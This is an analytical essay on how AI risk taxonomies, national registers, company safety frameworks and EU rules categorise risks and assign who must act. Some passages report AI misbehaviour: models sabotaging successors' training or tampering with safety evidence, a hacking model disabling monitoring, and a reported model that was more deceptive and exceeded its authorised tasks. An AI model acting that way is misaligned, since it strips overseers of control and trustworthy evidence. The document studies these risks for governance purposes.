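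For their taxonomy of mitigations, Saeri and colleagues chose 13 widely discussed documents, most of them from the US, the UK or the EU. They did not search systematically for others. They copied out every item that met their definition of a mitigation, grouped the items from four of the documents by theme, and drafted a taxonomy from the groups. They revised the draft over three rounds, testing it on a new document each time. The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories.

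| Category | Items | Share | Two largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57) |
| Governance & Oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency & Accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical & Security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |
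| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | – |

Most of the unclassified items concern quality assurance, strategy or culture, such as "avoiding hype". One item, designing models that cost too much to modify for malicious uses, is clearly technical.

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI contributed 203 items and a 2023 British government paper contributed 170, together 45% of the total, while a Californian bill contributed ten. A document that divides its advice into many small actions therefore affects the totals far more than one that sets out a few broad duties. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a remedy appears in these documents does not show how important it is or how many organisations have adopted it.

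The researchers tried using language models to extract the items, but the models sometimes missed remedies, merged several into one or invented them, so people checked the extractions against the documents. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, which a researcher then accepted or changed. Several researchers cross-checked the results, but they don't report how often two people working independently chose the same category, which would show how much a label depends on who assigns it.

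### Remedies that fit two categories

Red teaming is under testing and auditing, in the Operational Process category, but training a model to withstand attacks is under Technical & Security. The same engineers might find a weakness and then train the model to resist it, so their work on one weakness could fall into two categories.

Staged release means giving a model to a few users first and to more only after further checks. It is also an operational process, and Ready Research's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, an online draft of the same scheme, gives "capability threshold assessments" as an example. But the draft puts "deployment pause triggers" under governance. A company rule that no more than 1,000 people may use a model until it passes a security test would combine a release stage, a test and a pause trigger.

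Saeri and colleagues define incident response as covering both "protocols and technical systems". Their examples include drills and response plans, which need managers, and emergency shutdown and model containment, which need engineers. Telling other companies about the same incident belongs to a different category, Transparency & Accountability.

Saeri and colleagues list background checks on staff twice, as a technical and security measure when the purpose is to protect a model from theft, and as a governance measure when the purpose is to prevent conflicts of interest. The same human resources department would presumably carry out both, so the category depends only on the purpose of the check. Yet in an earlier version of their report, from July 2025, they aimed to group remedies by "similar actors", as well as by stage of the system's life and type of process.

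They acknowledge that risk management overlaps with disclosure, monitoring and the rules for release decisions, and that testing overlaps with safety engineering and outside access to models. They also worry that organisations may call almost any action against AI risk "risk management".

### Why the balance depends on two subcategories

Governance remedies appear to outnumber technical ones by about five to two. Most of this gap depends on how Saeri and colleagues classified their two largest subcategories. They put risk management under governance and testing under operational process, but another team could reasonably have counted testing as technical and risk management as an operational process.

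| Filing | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 248 | 101 |
| Testing and auditing moved to technical | 248 | 228 |
| Risk management moved to operational process | 123 | 101 |
| Both moved | 123 | 228 |

With both changes, technical remedies outnumber governance remedies by almost two to one. That probably overstates the technical share, because testing and auditing includes audits of compliance processes, which few people would call technical. At the other extreme, an analyst with only two labels could count everything outside Technical & Security as governance, which would give 714 governance remedies and 101 technical ones.

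Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their category boundaries affect how often each type of remedy appears. A board that used the published totals to divide a budget between engineers and compliance staff would be relying on those boundaries, not on a measure of how much work each group has to do.

### Governance as a risk in its own right

Lists also differ on whether governance can be a risk or only a remedy. *The AI risk repository* (2024), an earlier project by the same MIT group, includes "governance failure" among its 24 types of risk. It puts this type in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, alongside competitive dynamics and separate from the domain for failures of AI systems themselves. The researchers could place 87% of the 1,725 risks they had collected in this scheme, which allows a risk to belong to several domains.

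NIST's generative AI profile lists twelve risk areas, including false output, data privacy and information security. The list does not include governance, which the profile treats as a function ("govern") that an organisation performs to manage those risks.

If a risk register lists poor governance as a risk, it gets its own row, with a rating, a budget and an owner. If the register treats better governance only as a remedy, it appears in the action plan for some other risk, and that risk's owner has to pay for it. The owners of the privacy, bias and security risks might then have to split the cost of fixing a company's release process, even though none of them controls it.

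Governance failure is one of the risks covered by the most documents in AGORA, a dataset of AI laws, standards and similar texts that the MIT AI Risk Initiative rated with a language model. This is weak evidence of how often governance fails, since people write such documents to govern.

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, makes a much stronger claim. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) list governance as one of ten risk categories and call it "the primary failure mode in real incidents". They argue that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before release, not because bias is unsolvable.

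The paper cites no incident data for this claim. It relies on Eticas's experience of auditing more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, but does not report how many of those systems failed or how many failures the auditors traced to governance. It tests its method on a public benchmark, but only for privacy and bias. Eticas also sells audits, an interest the paper discloses, so it has a reason to see missing checks as the main problem. The claim may still be true, because people who have audited that many systems may well know things that no public database contains.

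Audits and public incident reports also cover different events. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51% of reported incidents had an intentional cause, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. Fairness audits are unlikely to cover this kind of misuse, because fraudsters don't commission them. These figures don't refute Eticas either, because someone could still blame the company that released the video tool without adequate safeguards.

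The claim also depends on whether one sorts incidents by cause or by harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise other taxonomies for listing harms, the mechanisms that produce them and their root causes side by side. A missing fairness check is a cause and discrimination is the harm, so the same incident could go under Governance or under Bias and Fairness. Sorting by cause will tend to favour governance, since one can think of a check that would have caught almost any failure. A fair test would compare systems that failed with similar ones that did not. If nobody had checked the successful systems for fairness either, the missing check would explain much less.

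Risk lists that include governance may define it differently. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match their categories to 18 other frameworks and find no counterpart to their governance category in the MIT repository. This may be because their category concerns a company's documentation and accountability, whereas MIT places governance failure among harms to society. A company's compliance office could address the first kind of failure, but a legislature or regulator would probably have to address the second.

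### When the category changes the rating

A category might also indirectly affect who has to fix a problem, by changing how serious the problem appears. Galdon Clavell and colleagues rate leaks of personal data from 0 to 5, depending on how often a model reveals the data in tests. The highest rating starts at 60% of trials if someone entered the data while using the model, but at 30% if the model memorised it during training, because the user had no part in that exposure and may not know about it.

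Suppose a model reveals personal data in 40% of trials. The leak gets the highest severity rating if the data comes from training, but a lower one if it comes from the user's input. Where severity determines who must approve a release, as in NVIDIA's policy, the two cases could need approval from different people. Both are technical problems, so a study that recorded only the technical or governance label would miss this difference.

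The thresholds are a first attempt, and Eticas expects to refine them. In its worked example, an older model, GPT-4-0314, never revealed an email address when simply asked. It did so in 51% of trials after seeing one example of such a leak, and in 84% after seeing three. The grade is based on the worst result, so the system got an E, the lowest. The grade indicates how urgently somebody should act, but not who should do it.

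### Standards that leave the owner open

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) describes four functions, govern, map, measure and manage, which are activities for an organisation rather than departments within it. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI, groups its controls under headings such as policies, internal organisation, resources and data. It requires organisations to assess the impact of their AI systems but, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out, does not list the risks they should look for. Companies can be certified under the standard, so somebody has to make sure the controls exist, but that is separate from deciding which engineer responds when a model goes wrong.

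Iyer (2026) argues in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* that neither document explains how an engineering team assigns ownership or decides to reverse a change, and nor does the EU AI Act. They are written for whole organisations and many industries. Technical lists of threats to AI agents classify what can go wrong with a system, such as an attacker hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads, but they do not identify which team is responsible when it does.

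In one of Iyer's scenarios, after a team updates its model, the average output stays the same but individual outputs vary more. Another team's software, which relies on a fixed cut-off, begins to fail occasionally. The model team sees nothing wrong because every output is within the model's stated limits, while the software team sees strange inputs it does not control. Both teams might agree that the fault is technical but still expect each other to fix it.

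To find out where such gaps arise, Iyer modelled three kinds of team: one that builds conventional software, one that combines it with AI, and one that works mainly with autonomous agents. In each scenario, a team gets 0 to 2 points each for detecting the failure, containing it, and having a clear owner to escalate it to. The unnoticed model update scores one point out of six, because someone can eventually restore the old model by hand. The team that works mainly with agents scores two or less in five scenarios, and the other two teams never score that low.

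Iyer then gave the third team named owners for the agreed behaviour of the agent's tools, the chain of actions an agent takes, and the boundary with other teams. All five low scores disappeared, although the team had no new monitoring or new powers to stop the system.

This result comes from a model, not from observing companies. Iyer assumed that teams working with agents lack these three owners, and acknowledges that the main finding fails without that assumption. A panel of three engineering managers recognised most of the scenarios and team characteristics, which offers some support but doesn't measure how companies divide the work. The exercise does show that a problem can have a precise technical category and still lack an owner. Iyer recommends that both teams jointly name an owner for the boundary between them, a role that labelling the problem "technical" or "governance" would not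 create.

### A register that names departments

The British government assigns each type of emergency to a lead government department, which assesses the risk, prepares for it and coordinates the response. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government, designates the lead departments, and a 2023 list in *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* sets them out. Readers can use the list to compare which departments lead on similar disruptions with different causes.

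| Disruption | Lead for one cause | Lead for another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Land transport in England | Strike: Department for Transport | Software failure: Department for Transport |
| Fuel supply in Great Britain | Strike: Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | Cyber attack: Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
| Space-based services | Malicious attack: Ministry of Defence, with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Any other cause: Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
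| Radioactive release in England | Attack: Home Office, in most cases | Accident at a civil nuclear site: Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |

The list assigns most disruptions by the sector they affect, so the same department leads on a strike and a software failure, even though one is an organisational problem and the other a technical one. Who leads depends more on whether somebody caused the harm deliberately than on whether the cause was technical or organisational. This partly fits Stone's argument that the accepted account of a cause determines who must act.

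The lead department for a risk is usually the one that already has the main policy responsibility and the relevant expertise, which suggests that ownership often comes before the category. The Treasury leads on disruption to financial services because it was already in charge of financial policy. The lead can also change while the category stays the same. In 2023 the environment department led the response to floods in England, and the department for housing and communities led the recovery, which needs different skills.

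If it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister and coordinates the response until there is a decision. Few users of the AI taxonomies have an equivalent, and Iyer's two teams would benefit from one. Since the public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic, the Cabinet Office has also co-led on risks that affect the whole system. The UK Government still kept the lead departments, arguing that duplicating their duties at the centre would make planning and communication less clear.

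### Where Britain puts AI

The UK's National Risk Register had no entry for AI in 2023, and the current edition, from July 2026, does not include AI among its 95 risks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains why. The government distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods, from chronic risks, which do gradual damage over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs.

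Labelling a risk acute or chronic changes how it is assessed. Acute risks get scores for likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, instead describes possible futures, on the grounds that ordinary probability estimates are less useful for long-lasting problems that affect many systems. It puts AI under "Technology and cyber security" and disinformation under "Societal", even though AI can produce disinformation. Its list of 26 risks has a column for the theme but none for an owner.

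Owners of other risks do part of the work. Whenever the government updates the register, they must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the emergencies they are responsible for. The department that plans for cyber attacks, for example, has to consider how AI makes attacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 edition also adds acute entries for the failure of widely used digital systems and disruption to data infrastructure, and an AI fault could presumably contribute to either.

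In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already covers them (written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Asked how the government coordinates preparations for such a loss of control, the department pointed to research by the AI Security Institute (reply also on Parallel Parliament).

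The department that keeps a register of AI risks does not necessarily lead the response to an emergency. Under the 2023 list, the Treasury would lead if an AI agent shut down a payment system, because the disruption would be to financial services, while the science department would lead if the agent shut down a telephone network. No entry covers an AI system that escapes human control and disrupts several sectors at once, so the Cabinet Office might have to decide during the emergency which department leads.

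If loss of control moved from the chronic list to the acute one, the scenario would need a likelihood, an impact score and a lead department for each phase of the emergency. The new label would create a formal duty that does not exist now. It would probably have less influence on who received that duty, because the science department already has the policy responsibility and the register.

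## How company safety frameworks assign risks to people

Frontier safety frameworks give more detail than taxonomies about who has to act, because companies name their own decision-makers in them. Most of their categories are dangers, such as biological weapons or cyber attacks, and few are labelled technical or governance. Their if-then commitments also require certain people to approve the safeguards. The published policies describe how this should work but give much less information about how it works in practice.

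### From a cyber test to the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated Critical could cause such harm in a way that has no precedent. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has been rewriting the policy since the summer of 2026, but it still used these thresholds that September.

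Suppose a new model can attack a reasonably well-protected computer network from start to finish without help. OpenAI staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has reached the High threshold. If it has, OpenAI needs security controls to protect the model, safeguards against misuse before public release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before wide in-house use. Staff describe these measures and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether the measures are good enough.

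The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and may do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Whoever makes the final decision must also provide the resources for safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

The risk category affects which protections OpenAI requires. A High rating in biology requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment, because a model that can hack well and act alone for long periods might disable the monitoring OpenAI uses to catch every other risk. Different engineers presumably do the work in each case, but the same group reviews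 it and the same person decides.

OpenAI also doesn't separate technical safeguards from organisational ones here. Its examples of oversight include software that watches an AI agent and a rule that a person must approve the agent's actions. When the software raises an alarm, OpenAI would either block the action or rely on people who had been shown in studies to understand such alarms and act in time. If OpenAI relied on people, an engineer who improved the alarm would also need to check whether they responded to it.

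### Two signatures at Anthropic

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. One of its four thresholds covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about its own safety.

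For this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal specialists write the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Either could presumably delay a release by withholding approval, although the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The officer also monitors whether the work gets enough resources.

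The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds relatively little to the risks other developers already create.

Here, classifying the argument differently changes who decides, even though the model and the danger are the same. The classification is also open to interpretation, because someone has to judge whether the comparison with rivals played a *major* role. The policy gives judgement calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of the two executives could determine whether the board and the trust get a vote.

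Anthropic requires at least one external reviewer to examine a report in full if it covers highly capable models and its public version leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the omissions are serious enough to require this review, so no single executive can prevent it by interpreting the rule narrowly.

### How other companies name the decision-maker

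Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a corporate governance body to approve the safety case for any model that reaches a critical capability level before its general release. A safety case is a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme or their delegates, and Meta's, from the same month, gives it to a leadership team.

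xAI's draft framework of February 2025 came closest to matching owners with categories. It proposed a separate risk owner for each area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. All three areas are dangers from a model, so even there the category identified an owner without saying whether the problem was technical or organisational.

| Company and risk | What the company must do | Who judges the safeguards | Who can stop a release |
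|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | Secure the model; guard against misuse before public release and against misalignment before wide internal use | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | Halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
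| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people; also the board and trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind (2025): harmful manipulation | Apply safeguards and write a safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body |

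In each row, senior management or a corporate body makes the final decision. The rows differ mainly in who advises the decision-makers and who can overrule them.

### Where persuasion went

OpenAI's framework had a category for persuasion until an update in April 2025 removed it. Before then, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), so a high score for persuasion could in principle have blocked a release.

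OpenAI gave two reasons. It believed that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it found that persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked risk. Those criteria require a harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not explain which criteria persuasion failed, though it stressed its definition of severe harm.

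Persuasion no longer had a threshold that required a report to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group before release, and three existing processes took over. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using the company's products to manipulate political views. OpenAI's usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and its investigators look for misuse such as covert influence operations. More of the work therefore fell to people who write rules for models and users, or who look for abuse once a model is in use. OpenAI said it would also keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

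OpenAI based its first reason on how the problem would be fixed. It mentioned its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where content comes from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. If legislators and industry groups have to solve the problem, testing one company's model may seem less useful. The accident investigators in Sweden reasoned similarly when they stopped their analysis at causes that already had an available remedy.

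However, this reason does not fully justify removing the category, because OpenAI kept biological weapons in its framework even though society would have to provide part of the defence. Its plan for a model with Critical biological capabilities includes contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness. A company can measure a model's abilities and also ask governments to act. The argument about severity is stronger, because it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a persuasive chatbot and even harder to test for that outcome in advance.

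Fortune found AI safety experts divided over OpenAI's update as a whole, with several praising the company for publishing it voluntarily. Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Both companies faced much the same technology, so the facts about the risk did not determine how they categorized it.

OpenAI later brought the risk back into its policies under another name. In May 2026 it announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI probably brought the risk back because the EU's Code of Practice requires providers to consider it.

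The new legal document also sets a lower threshold for severity than the Preparedness Framework. Its definition includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. If an AI-run influence campaign set off riots that killed 200 people, the harm would be well above that threshold but far below the severe harm in the Preparedness Framework.

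| | Before April 2025 | After April 2025 | Under the legal framework of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Persuasion | None in the Preparedness Framework | Harmful manipulation |
| Assessment | Risk rating before release | Continued study and investigations of misuse | No defined risk levels yet; mainly monitoring after release |
| Who answers for it | Safety Advisory Group and leadership | Staff responsible for model behaviour, usage rules and investigations | In the EU, OpenAI Ireland Limited and its board |

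The new category created a new formal duty and made a legal entity answerable for it, but it changed the daily work much less. OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand, and thirteen months after dropping persuasion it described its method of assessing manipulation as at an early stage. By contrast, it has three defined levels each for cyber attacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control.

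### Two other changes in April 2025

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a list of research topics. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the danger on its own. If a model proved able to help with such weapons, OpenAI planned to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. Access to secret information is a third factor, and it seems to explain both the move and the government's role.

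In the same update, OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills and more to continuous red teaming and tests of its safeguards, an approach it called more durable. Red teaming can reveal that a filter fails, while a drill can reveal that the person responsible for switching off the model cannot be reached. A company can therefore shift attention from its organisation to its technology by changing its testing methods, without relabelling any risk.

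### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety framework separated the measures the company plans to carry out whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The earlier version committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable even if other developers did not do the same. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that some of the current recommendations were once unilateral commitments.

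The most important of these was a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their safety measures. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

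Security requirements changed too. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and said that models reaching it would need protections beyond its existing standard, ASL-3. The present policy has a similar threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. The policy includes security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND only in its recommendations for the industry.

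The difference is greatest for models that could automate AI research itself:

| Concern | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Ambitious research projects on new forms of security | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it |
| Malicious insiders | Central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems search for problems | Controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive |
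| Dangerous goals in the model | Systematic tests of how the model behaves | A strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own |
| Who judges the case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with at least one outside reviewer | Third parties with authority over all leading developers |

As the last row shows, Anthropic's executives are responsible for the company's own plans. For its recommendations to the whole industry, Anthropic would prefer that responsibility sit with regulators or similar bodies that can decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. Until such bodies exist, nobody has a duty to make the industry follow the recommendations, though Anthropic promises to argue for them and to set an example.

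Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. But every company can make the same argument about the others and then treat the strictest measures as somebody else's job. Having a rival whose model is easier to steal also doesn't reduce the risk from a stolen model.

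Anthropic has tried to limit this by requiring itself to publish what it knows about competitors and how the comparison affected its decision, and to get approval from the board and the trust. OpenAI has a similar exception, but it does not require board approval. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Fortune's description suggests, which was that OpenAI could release a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

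Many of Anthropic's plans are also goals in a public "roadmap" rather than firm promises, and it reports its progress on them. One goal, from February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in meeting the January 2027 deadline. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported completing the work on 6 October 2026. A non-binding goal can therefore get people and money, at least when it is a research problem that the company's engineers want to solve. This example is weaker evidence about goals that would delay a product.

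### Stopping a release

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. The rating affected people who had no part in the tests, because OpenAI's 2025 policy requires the company to halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

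In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

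These grounds are technical because they concern a model's behaviour. The decision was one of governance because somebody had to accept a missed launch. OpenAI's policy assigns that decision to the chief executive or a delegate. Jain explained the decision in public, but that does not establish whether she made it, recommended it or announced it for someone else.

It is also unclear which category led OpenAI to stop the release. The 2025 framework does not track misalignment as a separate category, but its safeguards for models with High cyber capabilities must include protection against misaligned behaviour before wide internal use. If a model often exceeded its authority, it would be hard to argue that this protection was adequate. OpenAI may also have applied a separate standard for alignment. In either case, the episode is good evidence that a poor test result can stop a release at OpenAI,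 but weaker evidence about who has the power to stop one.

A case in which the advisory group and the chief executive disagreed would be more informative, because a recommendation and a veto have the same effect when everyone agrees.

### What outsiders assess

Outside assessors have paid more attention to how companies analyse risks than to who decides. In 2025, Campos and colleagues of SaferAI summarised early criticism of company frameworks. The main faults were that companies set no clear limit on acceptable risk, did not estimate risks in numbers, and did not search systematically for unknown ones. All three are faults of analysis, but the first also concerns who has the authority to set the limit. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set it, as the US aviation authority does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a company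 states no limit, its executives in effect set one each time they accept a level of safeguards.

Their governance proposal, a useful standard for comparison, gives each risk an owner, has a board oversee senior managers' decisions, and protects auditors from pressure by colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic both give their boards a role, but neither company's policy names a separate owner for each category of risk. OpenAI's reviewers are appointed by the leaders whose decisions they advise on.

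SaferAI later scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. These low scores show that companies leave out much that is normal in aviation or nuclear power. The scores are a poor guide to how companies behave, because assessors score the written policy, and a company could raise its governance score by describing a committee that has no influence. The total also depends on how many criteria each area gets, much as the balance of the 831 mitigations depended on how two subcategories were classified.

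Researchers who study the field also tend to leave governance for later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) goes through risk management stage by stage, from planning to mitigation, and identifies who is best placed to solve each problem. It leaves out reporting, monitoring and consultation, which others call "risk governance", to keep the project manageable. It also warns that an area with few listed problems may be poorly understood rather than well developed.

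The method is useful for studying labels because it classifies the type of problem separately from the actor. A problem may reflect a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict with established risk management, or a failure to do what everyone already agrees on. A developer, a regulator or an auditor might be the right party to address any of the three.

Companies are also choosing what outsiders may examine. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, will evaluate mostly technical subjects: the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, which is designed not to assess the results. An assessor of technical subjects might miss that the wrong person approved a release,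 and a reviewer of procedures might find no fault with the release of a dangerous model if the right person approved it.

Companies also give governance less space in their own documents. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the misalignment chapter has about 40 pages on claims about the models and the safeguards around them, while the description of the review before a model's internal use takes about one page. Outsiders therefore have much more material for checking the technical argument than for checking the decision. This does not mean that Anthropic neglects the decision procedure, since a procedure takes less space to describe than a set of experiments.

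### California's requirement

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required companies that develop the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's risk thresholds, safeguards, security and incident response. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out these processes.

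Under the law, a company may give the final decision to its chief executive, a committee or the board, and need not divide risks into technical and organisational ones. But a company that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a statement in the framework about who reviews a model can become enforceable.

This gives companies a reason to keep legal documents separate from voluntary ones, and both OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents because it does not want its Responsible Scaling Policy to cover every obligation. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. Safety and security leaders can propose changes to the legal framework, but the lawyers help determine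 which changes are needed. Classifying a commitment as a legal requirement therefore changes who maintains its wording, even when the same engineers carry it out.

The short section on responsibility in OpenAI's legal framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU code. It refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary framework for more detail on who decides about a release. Under that appendix, the chief executive makes the final decision. It is unclear whether the reference makes the appendix enforceable in California.

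## How EU law divides technical and organisational duties

The EU AI Act is binding on companies, unlike their own safety frameworks, which they can rewrite. Following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way for providers to meet some of the Act's duties. The code is a rare example of rules drafted through separate technical and governance working groups.

### One duty, two groups of drafters

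Article 55 of the Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models four duties. They must evaluate their models, including by red teaming; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyber attack. The article does not sort these duties into technical and governance ones.

The organisers of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice assigned technical and governance measures to different working groups. Working Group 3, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the text on "technical risk mitigation". Working Group 4, chaired by the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, drafted the text on "governance risk mitigation". Two other groups covered risk assessment, and transparency and copyright. The groups met separately. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the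 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists the technical group's meeting on a Monday in January 2025 and the governance group's on the Thursday.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) has three technical and eight governance commitments. The technical and governance sections both cite the same point of Article 55, the duty to mitigate systemic risks, so the Code splits one legal duty in two.

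The sections' contents do not closely match their labels. The technical section includes background checks on staff, which Saeri and colleagues listed under both headings, and training in recognising malicious insiders. It also covers whether to keep developing or releasing a model when its safeguards are inadequate, and how staff escalate that decision to management. The governance section includes risk assessment by outside experts, who need to know how to test a model.

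The third draft, from March 2025, reduced the 19 commitments on safety and security to 16, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, has 10. It drops the headings "technical" and "governance" and follows the steps of managing a risk, from identifying it to reporting on it.

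| Commitment in the second draft | Label | Place in the final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety mitigations | Technical | Commitment 5 |
| Security mitigations | Technical | Commitment 6 |
| Development and deployment decisions | Technical | Mainly Commitment 4, on whether risks are acceptable |
| Responsibility, resources and risk culture | Governance | Commitment 8 |
| Checks on the company's safety framework | Governance | Part of Commitment 1, on the framework |
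| External risk assessment | Governance | Part of Commitment 3, on risk analysis |
| Serious incident reporting | Governance | Commitment 9 |
| Whistleblower protection | Governance | Part of Commitment 8, under risk culture |
| Documentation and public transparency | Governance | Commitment 10 |

The remaining governance commitment, on notifying the AI Office, is no longer a separate commitment. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose models.

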